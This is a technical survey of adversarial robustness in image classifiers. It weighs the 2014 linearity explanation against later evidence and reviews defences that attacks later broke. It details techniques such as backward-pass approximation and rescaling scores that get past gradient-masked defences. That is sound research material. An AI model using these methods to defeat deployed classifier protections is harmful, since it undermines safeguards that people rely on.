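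Some of this agreement would occur without any linearity, since certain digits look alike. The radial basis network and softmax regression agreed 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the radial basis network is partly linear. The 84.6% figure also excludes attacks that fooled only the maxout network. Across all of the maxout network's errors, softmax regression made the same mistake 54.6% of the time, which implies that it classified about a third of those digits correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues concede in the 2014 paper that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes.

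Comparing weak attacks with strong ones is a more direct test. If the scores were linear throughout the ε-ball, a one-step attack would be nearly as strong as any other. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255 in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They attacked an ordinary network, then trained it further on adversarial examples and attacked it again.

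| Attack | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (1 step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Ordinary networks of this kind classify about 95% of unmodified images correctly. One attack step lowers that accuracy about 60% as much as 20 steps do, so the linear approximation is useful to an attacker but far from exact. For the more robust network, one step is almost as effective as 20.

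### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear except where a unit switches on or off, so its linear pieces can be counted. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, counted them along straight lines between two inputs. If a unit's input rises steadily from −1 at one end of the line to 3 at the other, the unit switches on a quarter of the way along. Between the first layer's switching points, the second layer's inputs also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation works for that layer and then for each later one. The result is exact apart from rounding.

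They drew lines from test images to adversarial versions made with the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas both ends would lie on the same piece if the network were linear around the image. They also usually crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinary networks on one of the two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

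Counting linear pieces can exaggerate nonlinearity, because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur examined three convolutional networks along lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 images, and found averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces per line. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 samples, however, about 90 to 220 evenly spaced gradient samples were enough to estimate the average gradient along the line to within 5%.

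They recognised that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient between an image and its adversarial version, even if the two lie on different linear pieces. They therefore compared the gradient at each image with the gradients on the pieces between it and its adversarial version, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was above 250%.

This is strong evidence against near-linearity, but the one-step attack can still work because its effect on the score depends only on the slope in the direction it moves. For example, if the attack moves along the first coordinate, the gradient could change from (1, 0) at the image to (1, 2.5) further along. That is a change of 250% of the gradient's original length, but the slope along the first coordinate stays at 1, so the score changes exactly as a linear approximation predicts.

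Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted pieces in networks trained for robustness, either with adversarial training or to pass a mathematical robustness check. These networks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks.

### Equally linear classifiers can differ in robustness

Tanay and Griffin gave a different explanation of adversarial examples, which they call boundary tilting. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary towards a direction with little variation and still make mostly the same predictions, but the tilt can bring the boundary very close to the data.

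Suppose the data are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Rotating a linear classifier's weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction changes only 0.2% of its predictions. But it reduces the distance to the decision boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 for a data point 1 unit from the centre in the first direction. An attacker can then reach the boundary by moving the point mostly in the second direction, in which the data barely vary.

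When linear support vector machines were trained to tell 3s from 7s with a strong penalty on large weights, the weights pointed within about 4° of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With a weak penalty, the angle grew to 83° and the classifier overfitted, with its error falling towards zero on the training digits and rising on the test digits. The weights then looked like random noise, and barely visible changes to a digit fooled the classifier, as similar changes fool GoogLeNet.

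The most extreme case came from rescaling the data to have the same variance in every direction, which magnified directions that contained almost only rounding error. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but changes on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. It was exactly as linear as the others, so linearity alone can't determine how robust a classifier is.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Tilting is consistent with the noise-like appearance of many attacks on deep networks, but overfitting can't be the whole cause. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million fresh points from two spheres, which left it little to overfit, and still found errors close to typical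 points. Overfitting also doesn't readily explain why networks trained on different data often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

### Training for low curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes, around test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A ReLU network's scores have no curvature inside a linear piece, so they compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, which captures the combined effect of the bends in between. A few extra passes of training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature.

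They then derived how curvature affects robustness. Suppose the loss at an input is c below the level at which the answer becomes wrong, the slope there is g, and the largest curvature in any direction is ν. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is at least

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

As the curvature approaches zero, this becomes c/g, the distance for a linear function. The table gives the guaranteed distance for c = 1.

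| Slope at the input | No curvature | Curvature of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |

Removing the curvature hardly helps when the slope is steep, but curvature largely determines the distance when the slope is small, because the loss can start out flat and then climb quickly. A robust classifier therefore needs a slope that is small at the data and stays small throughout the ball.

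To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised it directly. Their method, CURE, takes a short step from each training image in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and penalises how much the gradient changes. It never trains on the loss at the attacked image. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 rose from 0% to 36% for a ResNet-18 and to 41% for a larger network. Adversarial training reached 44% and 46% on the same two networks.

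To check for gradient masking, they used up to 100 attack steps, which lowered the larger network's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. They also tried an attack that needs no gradients, and it did no better. They concluded that linearity of the loss around the data helps robustness, contrary to the 2014 explanation.

Limits on curvature can also certify robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives them layer by layer. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the limit for the whole network is the sum of the limits for its layers.

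### A linear loss and a linear score

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity over the whole ε-ball. The gradient at an input x gives a straight-line prediction of the loss at every other point in the ball. Let γ be the largest error of this prediction. For any change δ within the ball,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ

The first term on the right is the change in the loss predicted by its slope. Under an ℓ∞ attack, this term is at most ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, which has the same form as the fall in a linear classifier's score. If both terms are small, the loss is nearly constant throughout the ball.

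They measured γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that it depended on the strength of the training attacks. With one or two attack steps, γ was around 10, and a strong attack reduced the finished network's accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%. Training with weak attacks had made the loss surface jagged near the data. Short gradient attacks then failed to find the network's errors, but the errors remained, so this nonlinearity gave no real protection.

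Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training loss as a penalty. A network trained with only this penalty, estimated in two steps, kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. Penalising the slope term as well worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet. At ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, the full method reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. It had no advantage at ε = 16/255.

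Penalising nonlinearity alone helps, even though a steep linear function is fragile, because the penalty applies to the loss rather than to the score. The usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−z)), is a curved function of the score z. Suppose the score is exactly linear and equals 2 at a data point, and an attack lowers it by 3. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise in loss from 0.13 to 0.48, but the loss actually rises to 1.31, an error of 0.83. If the score is a tenth as steep, the attack lowers it by 0.3 and the error is 0.005.

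Penalising the loss's nonlinearity therefore also penalises steep scores. Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this for the standard loss. If a particular quadratic approximation is accurate, the slope term is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. So when the network is fairly confident in the correct class, a small γ means that the predicted change in the loss is also small.

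This removes much of the apparent contradiction with the 2014 paper, which was about linear scores. A classifier with a steep linear score is fragile and has a strongly curved loss, so making a network's loss more linear makes the network less like that classifier.

### Robustness that appears late in training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported that ordinary training, without the modified objectives described above, can also produce robustness if it continues long after test accuracy has levelled off. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost as high as clean accuracy after 200,000.

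In one study, the number of units that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each data point often fell at first, rose while the network was fitting the training data, then fell again just before robustness appeared. Pictures of two-dimensional slices through the input space of an MNIST network showed that the bends between linear pieces had moved towards the decision boundary, which the study calls region migration. In one network, two windows near the boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 linear pieces, while two windows of the same size further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

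The slope was also greatest near the boundary. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, ran similar experiments and describe such networks as nearly piecewise constant, which is close to a step-like function. Training produced this without adversarial examples. They also proved that the density of bends near the data, averaged over small random shifts in the biases, gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies across the data. This links fewer bends to smaller slopes on average, but doesn't guarantee robustness around every image.

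The finding does not extend to most image classifiers in ordinary use, because Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Subtracting the average works against migration because it puts the point where the unit switches near the middle of the data, apart from a learned shift. When they added batch normalisation to networks trained on CIFAR-10, late robustness either disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the number of bends near the data kept rising.

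Long training can also cause gradient masking by making a network extremely confident. The gradient of the loss then shrinks roughly like e^(−z), where z is the score. At z = 110, the gradient rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in trained networks that classified voting data, and warns that they make a network look more robust than it is.

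Humayun and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one that does not use gradients, and found that robustness to it also rose late in training. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, confirmed the effect with AutoAttack in several architectures, so late robustness is not just an artefact of vanishing gradients. But their attack on an MNIST network used an ε of only 0.03, compared with the 0.3 that is standard for MNIST and the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used, so the result does not establish robustness at either of those larger sizes.

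Fahradyan and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. Late in training, a few values inside the network become far larger than the rest. Suppose one of these values is 100 and a unit in the next layer gives it a weight of 0.2. That value contributes 20 to the unit's input, so small changes in the other values are unlikely to switch the unit on or off. They proved that a large enough value keeps every switching point outside a given ball around the data point, if the other values and weights don't cancel this effect.

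To test the mechanism, they set the four largest values in a small vision transformer to zero. The number of bends near the data rose from 48 to 62, and the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random values made almost no difference. But zeroing the largest values also lowered clean accuracy from 72% to 59%, so general damage to the network may account for some of the lost robustness. The theorem explains why the network becomes linear near the data, but not why it becomes flat there.

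Nobody has explained why the bends move so late. Humayun and colleagues argue that concentrating them at the boundary is an efficient way to approximate a function that changes only there, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain the timing.

### Which parts of the 2014 explanation survive

Let the score gap be the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the gap is a linear function of the input throughout an ε-ball in ℓ∞, the same condition applies as for a linear classifier, and the rival can't win anywhere in the ball as long as

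score gap at the data point > ε·(sum of the sizes of the gap's slopes)

Two networks can both be exactly linear around an image, with the same score gap of 5, and still differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. With ε = 8/255, an attack can lower the gap by 15.7 and change the answer if the slopes sum to 500, but it can lower the gap by only 1.6 if they sum to 50. Vulnerability depends on the slope multiplied by ε, relative to the gap, and not on the number of bends in the ε-ball. A step-like function has a slope close to zero around the image.

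A function that is flat around every data point must still change between the classes, so its slope has to change somewhere outside the ε-balls. A step-like network is therefore more linear than an ordinary one within the ε-ball and less linear over the distance between classes. Humayun and colleagues observed this pattern, and the frequencies that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are consistent with it.

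Goodfellow and colleagues were right that many small changes along the gradient add up to enough to fool an ordinary network on most images, and that ordinary training doesn't require a function to be constant near the data. The mistakes that models share give some support to their account of transfer between models, although boundary tilting could also produce shared mistakes if different models tilt in the same directions.

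The 2014 paper's description of ordinary networks as nearly linear is not true in general, since the gradient changes greatly between an image and its adversarial version. Nor is it generally true that a network needs to be more nonlinear around the data to resist attack. The 2014 paper also attributed vulnerability to the nearly linear units that designers choose for ease of training. However, Qin and colleagues obtained much more robust networks by changing only the training loss. Their networks used softplus units, which are a smooth version of the ReLU and just as close to linear for large inputs.

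## Networks with built-in steps, and attacks on them

Qin and colleagues kept ordinary units and changed the training loss. Other researchers have built flat regions or jumps into the network itself instead of relying on training to produce them. Many of these designs withstood the first attacks against them, but stronger attacks usually showed that the decision boundary was still close to the data.

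### Units that respond only near a template

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a template μ and outputs exp(−β‖x − μ‖²). The output is 1 when the input x equals the template and falls towards 0 as x moves away, at a rate set by β. By contrast, a linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. Its average confidence in its errors was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for softmax regression. Confidence can be this low because an RBF network computes a separate probability for each class, so all ten can be close to zero. Its average confidence on clean digits was 60.6%, so a system that rejected low-confidence inputs could discard many attacked digits.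 Discarding them would not classify them correctly, however, and the network's robust accuracy was at most 44.6%.

RBF units also generalise poorly, because even a harmless change, such as moving a digit sideways, makes the image a poorer match for the template. Stacking the units in layers might have helped, but Goodfellow and colleagues could not fit deep RBF networks to the training data.

One obstacle to training is that the exponential is almost flat far from the template, which leaves hardly any gradient. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided this by training on the distance itself. Their network uses ordinary layers to turn the input into features, measures a distance d_k from those features to each class k, and chooses the class with the smallest distance. If the correct class is y, the loss is

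d_y + (the sum, over every other class k, of max{0, λ − d_k})

The gradient of the loss with respect to d_y is the same however large that distance is. The other terms of the loss push the wrong classes at least λ away. The network can also reject any input that is too far from every class. Habib Zadeh and colleagues report high accuracy on MNIST and strong resistance to several attacks.

However, the network measures distance between features, not between images. If a small change to an image moves its features from one class's region to another's, the last layer will assign the image to the wrong class. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the network may map an input it should reject into an accepted region.

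### Units that use only the largest difference

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to answer the suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that more nonlinear units might resist attack. In de Alfaro's units, small changes to many inputs can't add up. Each unit outputs

exp(−m²), where m is the largest of u₁|x₁ − w₁|, …, u_n|x_n − w_n|

The template is w, and the scale u_i sets how much the unit responds to input i. If an attacker changes every input by ε, m changes by at most ε times the largest scale, however many inputs there are. The output's steepest slope is √(2/e), or about 0.86, times the largest scale. (The paper prints the square of this expression, but its calculated bounds match the version here.)

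Suppose a unit has 784 inputs, all with a scale of 3, and the image matches the template exactly. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, the output falls from 1 to 0.91. An RBF unit with the same scales and Euclidean distance would fall to about 2 × 10⁻³¹, because it adds up the squared differences from all the pixels.

Ordinary gradient descent trains these units badly because the exponential is too flat far from the template and the maximum passes a gradient to only one input at a time. de Alfaro therefore trained them with a surrogate gradient, which replaces some of the true slopes. For exp(−z), the surrogate slope has size 1/√(1 + z), which is 0.22 at z = 20, compared with 0.000000002 for the true slope. The surrogate for the maximum also passes some of the gradient to inputs close to the largest.

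A network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST when trained with true gradients and 96.8% with surrogate gradients. The network could therefore represent a much better classifier than ordinary gradient descent found. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' hope that better optimisation would make more strongly nonlinear networks trainable. However, de Alfaro found Euclidean RBF units harder to train, even with surrogate gradients.

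The surrogate gradients also make attacks more effective. de Alfaro attacked the network using only its true gradients, and at ε = 0.3, ten steps of the fast gradient sign method left its accuracy at 93.3%, compared with 0.06% for a ReLU network. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the attack with the surrogate gradients. Accuracy fell to 78.9%, which shows that the attack with true gradients had missed some of the network's errors.

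Agrawal and colleagues also used interval arithmetic to show that the network's accuracy stays above 80% under any attack at ε = 0.2. Interval arithmetic works well here because taking a maximum doesn't add up the uncertainty in different inputs, as a weighted sum does. The network achieved this result after training only on unmodified digits.

Agrawal and colleagues' comparison with adversarially trained ReLU networks is less convincing. Their projected gradient descent attack, with 100 steps from each of 100 random starts, left an ordinary ReLU network at 81.2% accuracy, although a single fast gradient sign step had cut its accuracy to 2%. A well-tuned projected gradient descent attack should be at least as strong as that single step. They used a similar attack for adversarial training, so the resulting network was probably less robust than it could have been. They also ran all their tests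 on MNIST, whose nearly black and white pixels suit units that compare each pixel with a template, and left convolutional versions for later work.

### Steep outputs

Defensive distillation makes the final probabilities steeper. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network and reduced the gradients that attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

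The method trains two networks. The first divides its scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, such as "80% a 7, 10% a 1", and also divides its scores by T during training, but not in use. To produce confident answers in training despite the division, the second network has to learn scores about T times as large as usual. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that with T = 100, the average total size of an image's scores rose from 5.8 to 482.

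Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not move the decision boundary, and neither does applying any other increasing function to the score. But if the correct class scores 1 higher than its rival at a data point, the multiplication raises that gap to 100. The slope of the logistic function there falls from 0.2 to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which leaves a gradient-based attack with almost no gradient to follow.

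Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the scores by T again. They also corrected a weakness in the original attack, which changes a few pixels completely to make the network choose a particular wrong class. The attack had given equal importance to every change in a score, even one from −100 to −90, which hardly affects the probabilities. With both modifications, its success rate on the distilled MNIST network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had provided no protection. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same researchers, introduced three more attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

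### Saturated hidden units

Defensive distillation adds steepness only after the network has combined its evidence. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) instead tried to make the hidden units behave like switches. They were inspired by the branches of biological neurons, which often respond only when their input crosses a threshold.

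Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the loss for every unit that was not on a flat part of its activation function. For a logistic unit σ(z), the penalty is proportional to its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For a ReLU, it is proportional to the unit's output, which pushes the unit towards zero. They found that the penalty had to start at zero and increase gradually during training. This is consistent with units losing the gradient they need to learn when they saturate early.

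The resulting networks appeared more robust than adversarially trained ones. On MNIST, a saturated convolutional network kept 98.5% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, compared with 83.8% for an adversarially trained network.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) published a comment on that paper within a month. They trained similar networks and found that the attack failed for numerical reasons. More than 98% of the gradient values in the saturated logistic network were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so the "attacked" image was identical to the original.

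Brendel and Bethge dealt with slopes too small for the attack to use by making the logistic units less steep while computing the attack, then testing the attacked images on the original network. Suppose a unit computes σ(40v), where v is a weighted sum equal to 1 at the data point. Its slope with respect to v is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Replacing 40 with 4 changes the output from nearly 1 to 0.98 but raises the slope to 0.07. If an attacker can use that slope to push v below zero, the original unit switches from 1 to 0. In the ReLU network, the final probabilities were saturated, so Brendel and Bethge scaled down the scores instead.

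| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLUs | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks would fail in the same way. Their results do show that saturating the units isn't enough to make a network robust. The logistic network contained many steps, but small changes to the image could still move enough units across them to change the network's classification.

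### Thresholds on the input

Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow and three co-authors proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the digits record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break the near-linearity that the 2014 paper had given as the cause of adversarial examples.

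In the first tests on CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and adding adversarial training raised this to 80%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noticed a warning sign in these tests. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the accuracy from 80% to 67%, so an attack without access to the network did better than one with full access.

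The jumps in the code have no useful gradient, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each one with a ramp when computing gradients and kept the true code when computing the network's output. They call this surrogate gradient for the attacker backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% for the adversarially trained network. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under their attacks.

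The thresholds fail on photographs because they are set at fixed brightness levels rather than in the gap between classes. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 56% of them lie within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. An attacker can push any of these pixels across a threshold, and crossing it by any amount changes one entry of the code from 0 to 1. The MNIST thresholding layer works better because hardly any pixels have values near its threshold.

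Rounding an image's brightness values to fewer levels has the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues bypassed this defence on ImageNet by treating the rounded image as identical to the original when computing gradients.

### Activations that jump

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) put the discontinuities inside the network by keeping the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with values of 1.00 and 0.99 outputs (1.00, 0). If the second value rises to 1.01, the output jumps to (0, 1.01). The designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

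When each layer kept only the largest tenth of its values, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that as they moved away from an image, the score stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped, and then stayed roughly constant again. Several jumps occurred within a change of only 0.1% of the pixel range, about a thirtieth of ε, so the plateaus were far too narrow to cover an ε-ball.

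A gradient computed at one point is valid only while the same units remain the winners. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image, which gave a direction that lowered the correct class's score for many different sets of winners. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. They also suspected that the jumps could cause new errors by making the scores fluctuate even where a network without jumps would be confidently correct.

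The original tests included attacks developed on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues explain that two such networks can differ greatly internally, so attacks often fail to transfer between them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the tests left out a more capable attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

### Hard thresholds and the 0–1 loss

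A binarised network restricts its weights or activations to two values, such as −1 and +1. Developers usually train it with a straight-through estimator, a surrogate gradient that treats the hard threshold as if it had a slope of 1. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* points out that this is essentially the method Athalye and colleagues used for their attacks. Anyone who can train a network this way therefore already has a tool for attacking it, because the surrogate gradient is still available even though the hard thresholds hide the true one.

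Low precision can still affect robustness in other ways. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which binarised networks were at least as robust as full-precision ones against several attacks. It also compares logistic regression models trained to tell 3s from 7s with weights stored at different levels of precision. Several models with 5-bit to 8-bit weights, trained only on clean digits, were more robust than an adversarially trained full-precision model. Below 4 bits, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked digits. Rounding the weights of a linear classifier leaves it linear, so the gain in robustness must come from the values of the weights rather than from steps.

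Networks can also be trained without gradients. In *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, Xue (2021) combined hard-threshold units with the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong answers, and trained the networks by stochastic coordinate descent. This search adjusts a few randomly chosen weights at a time to find changes that reduce the loss. On some image benchmarks, the networks' accuracy came close to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

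This shows that networks with hard steps can be trained, but the search is slow. A coordinate search has to test its changes one after another, while a single gradient computation gives a direction for every weight at once. Xue used several shortcuts to make the search practical, including starting from previously trained weights.

Xue's main argument for robustness is that many different sets of weights give the same 0–1 loss. Separately trained networks may therefore have different decision boundaries, which would make attacks harder to transfer between them. This could help against an attacker who has no access to the network, but it doesn't move any particular network's boundary away from the data. Xue therefore also tested attacks that query the network directly and use only its final answers.

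### Telling a flat region from a hidden gradient

All these attacks got around gradient masking, which had misled many researchers, as Athalye and colleagues found. They examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees, all accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

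Not all of these defences used steps. Some made random changes to the input or the network, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Others passed the input through so many stages that gradients vanished or became enormous. The attackers averaged over the randomness and replaced the long computation with a simpler one.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

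- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network works better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds errors in the ε-ball that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Increasing ε does not make the attack more successful.

The third sign is useful because an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with one from another class, so an attack that still fails must be flawed. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. They found none of the signs in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks did not refute its reported robustness.

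A more direct check is to measure how the score changes over distances comparable to ε. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ordinary network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but comparing the scores at two points further apart still shows which way the scores are changing. If the score were flat throughout the ball, these comparisons would show no change. An attack that uses only the network's final answer can also succeed without a gradient.

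Attacks transferred from another network are less informative. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The same researchers examined thirteen defences from major conferences and found that every one was less accurate under attack than reported, although most of the defences' creators had tried to design attacks against them. No single attack worked on all thirteen. Passing a fixed set of tests is therefore only moderate evidence of robustness, while the guarantee that Agrawal and colleagues calculated also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

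### Why hidden gradients weaken adversarial training

Adversarial training depends on finding inputs that the network gets wrong. If steps in the network block the attack used in training, those errors never enter the training data. For example, an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against the attack it had trained on but only 30% against a stronger one, 17 percentage points worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues likewise concluded that k-winners-take-all made adversarial training worse.

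The fast gradient sign method itself contains a hard step, because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that training therefore can't account for how the attack will change as the weights change. They tried smoother attacks without this problem, but training on these worked less well, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

Making the network smoother has worked better. Xie and colleagues reported in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that replacing ReLUs with smoother activations improved adversarial training. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. A smooth activation's slope changes gradually, which can help both the attacks used in training and the weight updates based on them.

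Smooth units can still form a step-like function, with a gradual slope in the gap between classes. If part of that slope lies inside an ε-ball, an attack can follow it to a misclassified input, and training can use its gradient to move the boundary away.

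## How much robustness training reaches on images

Adversarial training trains a network to classify correctly throughout the ε-ball around every training image, so it most directly tests whether training can produce flat regions where they are needed. It has produced a step that is visible in the weights of a network trained on handwritten digits. On photographs, it has made networks far more robust, but the best ones still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks of the usual size.

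### From one attack step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean MNIST digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that they recomputed as the weights changed. The network's error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely resemble the worst case. A stronger attack might have caused more errors in the adversarially trained network.

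Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step attack with projected gradient descent. At each training step, they attacked a batch of images, held the attacked images fixed, and updated the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the images fixed. If the attack finds the worst change within the ball, the gradient at that point also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, since ReLUs have a kink and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack fell steadily in their experiments.

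They also checked whether the attack was missing much worse points. They restarted it from 100,000 random places in the ball around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. More restarts would therefore be unlikely to help the attacker, although this can't rule out a rare, much worse point that gradients don't lead to.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the resulting network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits altered by the strongest attack tested. The table gives the same paper's results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

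| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On seven-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained on the one-step attack resisted only that attack, while one trained on a seven-step attack withstood the other attacks tested about as well as it withstood projected gradient descent.

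The objective is to keep the loss low throughout the ball, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the score flat. A score that falls from 5 at the image to 3 at the worst nearby point has a loss of only 0.05 there. Some later methods encourage flatness more directly. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version.

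### A step learned on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect most of its weights. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, only three did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are constants. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. A second network, trained from different random weights, had learned the same kind of layer.

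Suppose a filter computes ReLU(x − 0.3). An attacker with ε = 0.3 can brighten a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at zero. Two such filters with different thresholds are enough to build a step that is flat at both ends. Gradient descent learned the thresholded filters here, while Schmidt and colleagues later built a layer with such steps by hand.

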